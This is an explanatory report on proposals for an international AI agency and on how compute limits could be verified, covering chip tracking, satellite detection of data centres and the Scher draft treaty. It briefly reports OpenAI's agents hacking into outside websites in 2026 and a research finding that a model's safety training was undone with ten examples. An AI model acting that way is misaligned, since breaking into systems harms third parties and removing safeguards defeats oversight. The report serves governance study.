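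A low rate of exit could mean that membership is valuable, or that it requires so little that leaving is not worth the trouble. If obligations drove states away, the strongest organisations should lose the most members. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no such pattern. Their earlier article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), cites one study that found more exits from organisations with more authority and another that found no relationship. The NPT imposes heavy obligations, yet only North Korea has left it.

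States that quit economic organisations were less likely to conclude a two-country trade deal the following year. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that other governments may see the exit as a broken commitment.

An organisation usually survives the loss of a member. It is more likely to close when a founder leaves, but the departure of an economically powerful member is associated with a better chance of survival, perhaps because it prompts reform or leaves the remaining members more united. The United States, which has left the WHO, was both a founder and its largest economy, so these averages are of little help in predicting how the WHO will fare.

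### What the United States left in January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them within the UN. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) described them as contrary to American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. According to ASIL, the State Department also called them redundant, mismanaged or ineffective.

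The full list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes the UN climate convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the International Renewable Energy Agency, the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. A state cannot leave that department, because it is part of the UN's staff and has no members. For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows.

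The order does not name the IAEA, ICAO, the ITU, the Universal Postal Union or the International Energy Agency, though it said the review was continuing. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of them are on the list. Their publisher, the UN University, is also on the list, but readers can check their claim against the names.

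Few, if any, of the 66 bodies could inspect the United States or penalise it, so the order recovered very little authority. It saved money and removed American support from work the administration disliked, especially on climate. The United States stayed in ICAO and the ITU, which its airlines and satellite companies rely on, even though both can adopt binding rules.

### Penalties, help and membership

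The treaty features associated with better results often differ from those that attract members. In the pooled studies, treaties outside trade and finance tended to have better results when they had penalties and few negotiators. Among more than 200 global environmental treaties, those with precise obligations attracted fewer members and those offering assistance attracted more. An agency that almost every state has joined may have attracted them by asking for little, so wide membership alone does not show that it is successful.

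Oversight and transparency are still worth including despite their poor results, because someone has to detect a breach before anyone can penalise it. An agency that publishes reports, as ICAO does, also needs someone with the power and a reason to act on them.

Assistance is useful when governments want to comply but cannot, and it also gives poorer states a reason to join.

A small group of countries can agree on strict rules more easily, but countries that join later then have to accept rules they didn't help decide. Most countries that apply the Financial Action Task Force's standards had no vote on them.

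## What kinds of international AI agency have been proposed?

No worldwide body can inspect an AI company, block a model or penalise a government for supervising its developers badly. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed agencies that could do all three, as well as agencies with much milder powers. The proposals fall into five kinds according to the agency's main task:

| Kind | Main task | Existing body it resembles |
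|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Assess the evidence for governments | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Standards body | Certify countries that regulate AI companies properly | ICAO, the FATF |
| Inspectorate | Check developers directly | IAEA |
| Joint laboratory | Build or study advanced AI on behalf of its members | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |
| Treaty to halt development | Stop work beyond agreed limits | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |

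*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, gave one of the first lists of possible agencies: a commission to establish scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project on safety research. Later that year Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the wider literature and identified seven functions for such agencies, including emergency response and the enforcement of restrictions. Governments have since shown most interest in spreading access, which is what many poorer countries want from an AI body.

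### A scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They write a yearly report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it.

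The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach by the UN. The panel cannot bind or inspect anyone, so the United States was objecting to a UN role in AI rather than to a loss of authority.

Governments approve the main summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. The AI panel's scientists do not need that approval, so they can write faster and more bluntly, but governments can disown the results more easily.

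A panel that reviews published research will always learn late about the most capable models, because companies use them internally before anyone outside can study them. It can contribute more on questions that companies have little reason to investigate. According to the Berliner Zeitung, one of the panel's papers stressed the value of testing models in local languages. Vukosi Marivate, a panel member from the University of Pretoria, said that models did much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles.

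### A body that certifies countries

Trager et al. (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies, much as ICAO grades aviation regulators. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country might have to apply both restrictions to be certified, so each new member would make staying out harder.

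Trager returned to the idea in Foreign Affairs in December 2026, proposing a version he thinks governments could set up within months. They would found it through a summit or ministerial declaration, as the G7 founded the FATF, and members would write its standards into their own laws. The standards might bar companies from releasing models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. They might also require outside safety evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it.

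Members could refuse AI services from badly regulated countries and withhold what those countries need to build their own AI. Trager lists Dutch lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, along with German optics, South Korean memory, and Japanese and Taiwanese materials.

Trager argues that reviewers could learn whether American law makes companies report AI incidents by reading the law, without visiting California. Reading it would show what companies must do but not whether they do it, which is why the FATF grades the two separately. To help check whether companies follow the law, Trager would use data from the companies that supply computing power and information that leading developers agree to share.

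The threat of exclusion would work well on a country with a small AI industry. It would be much harder to use against the United States, home to most of the leading developers, because members would be cutting themselves off from models their own companies use. Trager thinks the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. The suppliers he lists could make it hard to stay out, since neither country could quickly replace Dutch machines. But the Netherlands tightened its controls on selling those machines to China largely under American pressure, and restricting sales to the United States would be a much bolder step.

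### An inspection agency

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, popularized the comparison with the IAEA in May 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence* they proposed that any project above a certain level of capability or computing power should answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they released a model. It would leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

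At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again compared AI oversight to the IAEA, saying the world might need a similar body that could respond quickly to changing circumstances. That May, OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. The article does not mention inspections, so this body would be closer to a standards forum than to the inspectorate proposed in 2023. OpenAI would benefit from rules that also bound its competitors, although that is not an argument against the rules.

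Other proposals call for inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that they work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question employees and examine the hardware, which would make an unapproved training run very hard to hide.

Shlomit Wagman, writing in Fortune (2026), considers the nuclear comparison mistaken and prefers the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as a model. States built nuclear weapons in identifiable plants and ran tests that others could detect, whereas private companies develop advanced AI on commercial infrastructure around the world.

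Her contrast is too simple, because Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme from inspectors, and companies train the largest AI models in data centres that are hard to conceal. But she is right that private ownership matters, because a government that agreed to inspections would expose a company's trade secrets as well as state secrets.

The heads of AI companies have lately put more effort into plans for American regulation. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led standards body (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves.

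Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed compulsory outside tests and a legal power to block releases, modelled on the American aviation regulator, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. On 30 November he set out five principles for a federal law. One would give independent assessors the same access inside a company as its employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

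Other countries would have no vote in an American regulator, however it was designed. An international standards body could still build on such a regulator, because it would need competent national regulators to certify.

### A joint laboratory

CERN lets European countries share particle accelerators that none of them would build alone. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* explains that "CERN model" is shorthand for a treaty-based group of countries that pools money, shares infrastructure and jointly oversees a high-risk technology.

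In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published one of the fuller plans, for a European-led laboratory that would develop trustworthy AI and be open to other countries. It would cost roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. Private investors put $286 billion into American AI in 2025 alone, according to Stanford's AI Index, which Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* cites. With its much smaller budget, a public laboratory could do a great deal of safety research but would struggle to build models as capable as those of private companies.

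CERN also publishes its results, but a laboratory studying how AI might help someone make a weapon could not publish everything. Its members would have to agree on who could see what, which physicists at CERN rarely need to do.

A more drastic version would give the laboratory a monopoly on developing the most advanced AI. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, whose members would ban such work everywhere else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most tasks.

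Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find that an international monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than other arrangements but might erode national sovereignty. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants used similar reasoning in 1946 when they proposed that only an international authority be allowed to do dangerous nuclear work.

The monopoly would also repeat the problem that made the Soviet Union refuse in 1946. Whichever governments controlled the laboratory's board would control the technology, and a country that expected to be outvoted would have little reason to close its own companies' projects. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, a verification system or an effort to stop the technology spreading is most feasible.

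### A treaty that halts dangerous development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. To prevent this, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the institute drafted a detailed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would cap the computing power used to train AI and place large groups of AI chips under monitoring.

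Under the draft, the agency would have an executive council of member governments and a technical secretariat led by a director-general. The secretariat's divisions would track chips, verify how their owners used them and oversee controls on research. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons also has an executive council and a technical secretariat.

The research controls would go further than nuclear safeguards, which track nuclear material but leave physicists free to publish. Scher and colleagues want them because better algorithms could let a developer build a dangerous model without exceeding the cap on computing power. The agency would have to decide which research questions to put off limits to computer scientists, and a mistaken ban could stop harmless research for years.

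Political objections are at least as serious. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, considers a milder plan, a slowdown that would begin once AI reached agreed risk thresholds. Even this would depend on Washington and Beijing trusting each other to stop, though both associate AI with survival and military advantage.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade in order to get a mutual agreement. China might respond by speeding up its own chip production, which would leave the United States with less leverage next time.

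Some people in the industry now want limits too. When Amodei published his principles, he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Altman and Brockman responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities. A company can delay its own model without a treaty, but its competitors don't have to do the same.

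### The declarations of autumn 2026

The governments that signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September went further towards proposing an agency than any large group of states had before. The text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, urges UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Governments would then have to meet because of what a model could do, before it had caused any harm.

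By the end of October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call, according to *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026). The original signatories did not include the United States, China or Britain. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France did not sign either.

President Macron's own meeting on 9 November produced the Paris Call, also known as the Paris Declaration. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) mentions the September call approvingly but does not repeat its proposal for an institution. It commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The full text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds that they will publish the non-sensitive results. Developers promise to disclose known risks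 and to build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training. All signatories commit to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, but leave open "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The published counts of signatories differ:

- Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, lists six countries and ten companies. The countries are France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain.
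- The Dutch government's list of 10 November has nine countries and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI.
- Two weeks later, Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, dpa-AFX reported.

The declaration stayed open for signature, which probably explains most of the growth. Macron also counted leaders, and two leaders from the same country can sign, as Finland's president and prime minister did in September. His 18 may therefore represent fewer than 18 countries.

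OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration in Paris. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked means of enforcement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the Élysée's announcement. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI would be prominent in Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

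On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments there to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted compatible national rules rather than a single global set, with outside checks on advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents.

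Much of the Bridgetown meeting concerned access. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share. The Berliner Zeitung reported that Guterres wanted a fund, starting with about $3 billion, to help countries build AI capacity, but the summit's declaration named no donors. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that if an AI agent hacks a Barbadian bank, the laboratory that made it should pay, and that her government should be able to switch off AI it has bought. Safety proposals from rich countries often overlook these concerns. Barbados could require an off switch in its purchase contracts without an international agency, but to collect compensation from an American laboratory it would probably need a court or arbitrator that both sides recognised.

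Macron told the same summit by video that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles before selling in a market. LaForge and Orr want middle powers such as India, Brazil, South Korea and the EU to combine their markets and admit only AI that has passed agreed safety tests and independent audits. Countries could begin this without a new organisation, and a treaty could follow. LaForge and Orr hope to have a common plan ready for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

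### Washington and Beijing

Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. He also said in those remarks that the technology had some bad elements and that people had to watch it.

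Trump's government has favoured voluntary rules at home. On 29 September he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force and does not involve other governments.

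China says it wants global rules, but it signed neither the September call nor the Paris declaration. In 2026 it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 countries. The organisation's stated aim is to help developing countries adopt AI. According to a column in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, all the founding members belong to China's Belt and Road programme of foreign construction and investment, and the organisation will also invest in infrastructure and transfer technology. The column cites a Reuters report that the US State Department was preparing to press partners in American-led AI initiatives to choose sides.

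A poor country may reasonably choose an organisation that offers computing power over one that offers safety standards. The Chinese body could therefore attract many members without doing anything about dangerous models, and its members might be slower to join a separate safety agency.

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of that week, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House called these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text used "AI" throughout, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

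Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need to tell Beijing quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But before the Shenzhen meeting, the investor Stephen Wu said the test was whether the text defined an "incident" and specified who would answer at each end. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

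Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no written statement that included the agreement. China's foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

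Nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The newer promise covers more than that agreement but is less exact.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, advise the two governments to keep such disputes out of the safety talks, leave the talks to technical experts and exchange test methods without binding commitments. So far, both governments have instead run the dialogue through trade negotiators, who have other issues to bargain over.

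### The case against a new agency

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London research institute, argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that the IAEA was a poor precedent for governing AI. Its inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, whereas AI is largely software that people can copy. Governments had also seen what nuclear weapons did before they agreed to control them, while experts disagreed about whether AI threatened humanity at all.

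The objection about evidence has weakened since OpenAI's agents hacked into outside websites in 2026, because experts no longer have to rely only on hypothetical harms. The objection about software still holds for models that companies have already released for public download, because inspectors cannot recall the copies.

In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expected a "regime complex", meaning several institutions with overlapping tasks, because they thought the problems too varied and the politics too difficult for any single body. They also pointed to lasting differences over how to govern digital technology. The United States has favoured markets, the European Union has put more weight on rights, and China has kept the state in control.

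In March 2024 Klein and Patrick wrote that the search for a single institution had faded. The September 2026 call revived it, but governments have so far acted much as Klein and Patrick predicted, with separate initiatives in Paris, Bridgetown and Shanghai and a bilateral channel between the two main rivals.

Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) sees an advantage in this variety because different national systems can achieve equivalent results, which lets governments coordinate without a single authority or uniform rules. Aviation regulators do this when one accepts another's certificate. But in aviation, ICAO defines what counts as equivalent and checks each regulator against that definition, and no body does either for AI.

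Overlapping institutions also let governments and companies choose the most lenient one. A developer could sign the Paris declaration, which has no penalties, and cite it when a government proposes a law with penalties. Another forum would make this easier unless it could check what its members did.

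## What could an AI agency check, and what would inspectors have to see?

An AI agency could count chips and watch the largest data centres with methods that mostly exist today. Checking what the chips are used for would be harder, and no known method could find every small site or recall a model that people have already copied. The more closely an agency checked how companies use their chips, the more code, data and military activity its inspectors would have to see.

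### Uranium, chips and copies

Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of a material that they can weigh. If someone steals a kilogram, the store holds a kilogram less.

AI developers need specialised chips, training methods and data to produce a model, which is a large file of numbers called weights. An agency could count the chips, but it could not count methods or models in the same way, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

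Chips are probably easier to track at the factory than uranium is. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits, and three firms make the fast memory the processors need (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI auditing, makes the same comparison in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, pointing out that the world has one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers.

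Once chips are in use, they are harder to inspect than uranium. Enrichment leaves traces for years, but a chip used for 100 days on a forbidden training run looks the same afterwards as one used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore need a record made while the chips were running. A stock of weapons-grade uranium is also suspicious on its own, whereas the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes computing power as much more dual-use than fissile material for this reason.

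Checks on chips can't reach models that companies have already released for download. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that people can run the smaller ones on ordinary computers. A limit on the size of training runs would also miss some changes to models, because they take very little computing power. In one experiment that Gomes cites, researchers undid a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

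### How many chips a training run needs

Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100s, after an Nvidia chip that can do about 10^15 operations a second at a standard precision. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for one another, so suppose that each manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the maximum. Then:

chips needed = total operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 × days)

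where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundredth of that, about 290 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten allow roughly 1 kW per chip, so the larger run needs a site of about 29 MW and the smaller one about 0.3 MW.

Published proposals would ban training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest is in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The last column below is a rough judgement based on their estimates and those of Koopmanschap and Barten.

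| Training run | Chips for 100 days | Power | Could outsiders find an undeclared site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | Almost certainly |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | Probably, unless the owner hides it well |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | Uncertain |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | Unlikely |

A developer can also use fewer chips for longer. A site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellite images reliably show, would take 290 days to complete the 10^26 run, compared with 100 days for 29,000 chips. An agency that wanted to prevent such runs would therefore have to find sites with far fewer than 29,000 chips.

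### Finding sites that nobody declared

Large data centres are hard to hide mainly because of their cooling. At about 10 MW, operators install cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 MW comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish the true lower limit, and they accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find data centres below 10 MW.

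Electricity records are a weaker guide. A data centre draws a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified.

The number of sites to check also grows quickly as the limit falls. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The IAEA covers about 1,300 facilities for about €115,000 each a year. At that price, checking the data centres above 10 MW would cost at most about €150 million a year, and checking all those above 0.1 MW would cost between €1.1 billion and €3.5 billion. Many of these sites hold no AI chips, but an agency would have to confirm that. The cost per site might be higher, because Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous access to the chips, at least at first.

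Sales records are a second way to find chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located only about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after more tracing.

A million chips could support about 35 simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^26 FLOP each. At a single site they would draw a gigawatt and be too conspicuous to hide, so the danger is that owners have spread them across smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one near the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

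If the agency tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, it would have to search for existing chips only once, when the agreement began. Tracking would have to improve considerably for this to work. According to Gomes, the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, enough to finish a 10^25 run in two months.

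### What each check would reveal

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips, from usable now to speculative. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compared six layers of checking. The table draws on both papers and on the Scher draft.

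| Check | Readiness | What a state or company would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Possible soon | Who owns which chips, and where they are |
| Data-centre declarations | Usable now, but governments mostly take companies' word | Location, size and power supply of each site |
| Visits | Usable now | Buildings, equipment and security arrangements |
| Records of chip use | Partly usable where the owner cooperates | What customers run, and for a full check, code and data |
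| Reporting built into chips | Years of research away | Possibly only totals, but rivals would want to examine the chip's design |
| Evaluators' access to models | In use by agreement | The model's behaviour, and perhaps the model itself |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Closest to ready | Names of key staff, and whatever they know |

Ansari's main finding is that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. The tools that work now mostly show where chips are and who has them.

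A chip's location can be checked remotely by timing how long it takes to reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds cannot be more than 600 km from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would use a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new but not invasive, unlike on-site inspection, which it classes as established but invasive. It suggests testing such methods on American export controls first, because a later AI agreement could also use them.

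Inspectors would visit to confirm that the chips in the building match the register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that they also install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, to show whether anyone adds, removes or alters them. The cameras could not show what the chips are calculating. The IAEA already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras.

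An agency would need records of chip use for that. Cloud companies already log how many chips each customer uses and for how long. In tests on data from one supercomputer, software recognised AI training correctly 95% of the time, but nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to disguise their work.

Baker and colleagues propose fitting devices outside the chips, some to copy the data that passes between chips and others to measure power use. Inspectors could then rerun a sample of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust, and check that the results match and that the declared work accounts for all the computing. Companies could add such devices to chips they already own, but engineers still have to build and test them. The *Fingerprinting* paper gives only a schematic design for a traffic recorder.

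Chips that can automatically report their own activity would need the fewest visits. Nvidia's H100 can already prove to an outsider what software it is running, but this does not yet work across many chips at once, and large training runs use thousands. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure system would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful because they think owners could refit existing chips within one or two years once the technology is ready.

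A government body can already test a model if the developer agrees, as the UK's AI Security Institute has done before some models were released. An agreement would also need a way to confirm that the company later uses the same model that was tested. Baker and colleagues think that, for any rule, much of the problem is identifying which models, data and code a company used.

Whistleblowing needs no new technology. How well it works depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are, and a government that ordered the breach could punish anyone who reported it. Scher and colleagues note that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for advanced AI research, so inspectors could interview a good share of them.

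### Inspecting without copying

A company has more to lose from an AI inspection than from a nuclear one because a model's weights, unlike a reactor, can be copied and taken away. Someone who copies them gets most of the model's value, and the owner may never notice. Training data can also include health records, trade secrets and classified material.

The Scher draft would require a developer to show the agency all its code and data before any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The agency could ask for copies of the model during training and at the end. In return, agency staff would view the data under supervision, the site would log their access, and inspectors could not remove storage devices.

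An earlier version of the treaty, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would have the agency keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a breach. The later text has the agency share that information with the United States and China so that each can check independently. Both governments would be more confident in the results, but American and Chinese companies would in effect be reporting their work to each other's governments.

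Sealed devices and trusted clusters are meant to solve this by having a machine compare the records and show inspectors only whether they match. Each side would then have to trust the machine. China would worry about hidden flaws in a device designed by Americans, and the United States would worry about a Chinese one, so Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the equipment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that sharing the more complex technologies required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

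Military and intelligence agencies also run large computing centres. Scher and colleagues would allow sensitive sites more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, and admit that other members might find this unfair. Their draft would also gather chips at declared sites, partly so that other countries could disable them if a member broke the agreement. A register of data centres would therefore be a list of targets. The Soviet Union feared in 1946 that inspections would produce such a list, and Iran fears the same now.

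### The limits in the Scher draft

The draft sets five main limits, in FLOP and in H100s:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Runs below 10^22 need no permission.
- Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.

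The last rule supports the others. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An undeclared cluster could therefore pass the lower threshold but would be too slow to be useful for passing the upper one. Scher and colleagues assume chips about two and a half times as productive as those in the example above. At the example's rate, the runs would take 18 days and about five years.

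The treaty's upper limit is strict enough that it would have banned DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and was close to the best available in August 2025. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by the middle of that year, and the treaty would let their owners keep using them.

Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and the earlier draft describes many of its numbers as guesses. They think sites with 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find. They concede that enforcing the 16-chip limit would probably be hard, yet they think it might have to fall to eight.

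The draft also concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to speed up dangerous research much. If that changed, inspectors would also have to check what models were doing for their users, and Scher and colleagues are unsure how difficult that would be.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues believed that their treaty would be enough "if implemented today" but that new capabilities or methods could weaken it. They repeated this judgement when they published the treaty in conference proceedings in July 2026.

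### Why a fixed limit weakens

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed has fallen by a factor of three each year:

operations needed after n years = operations needed today ÷ 3ⁿ

After a little over four years, the compute needed falls a hundredfold, so what takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24. The site in the earlier example would shrink from 29,000 chips and 29 MW to 290 chips and 0.3 MW, and satellites that could find it today would probably miss it. A run of 10^22 FLOP, which the draft leaves free of oversight, would produce what a run of 10^24 does now.

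Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress. Developers can also improve a finished model through further training, teach a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or let a model compute for longer when it answers. A limit on the original training run does not cover any of these methods well.

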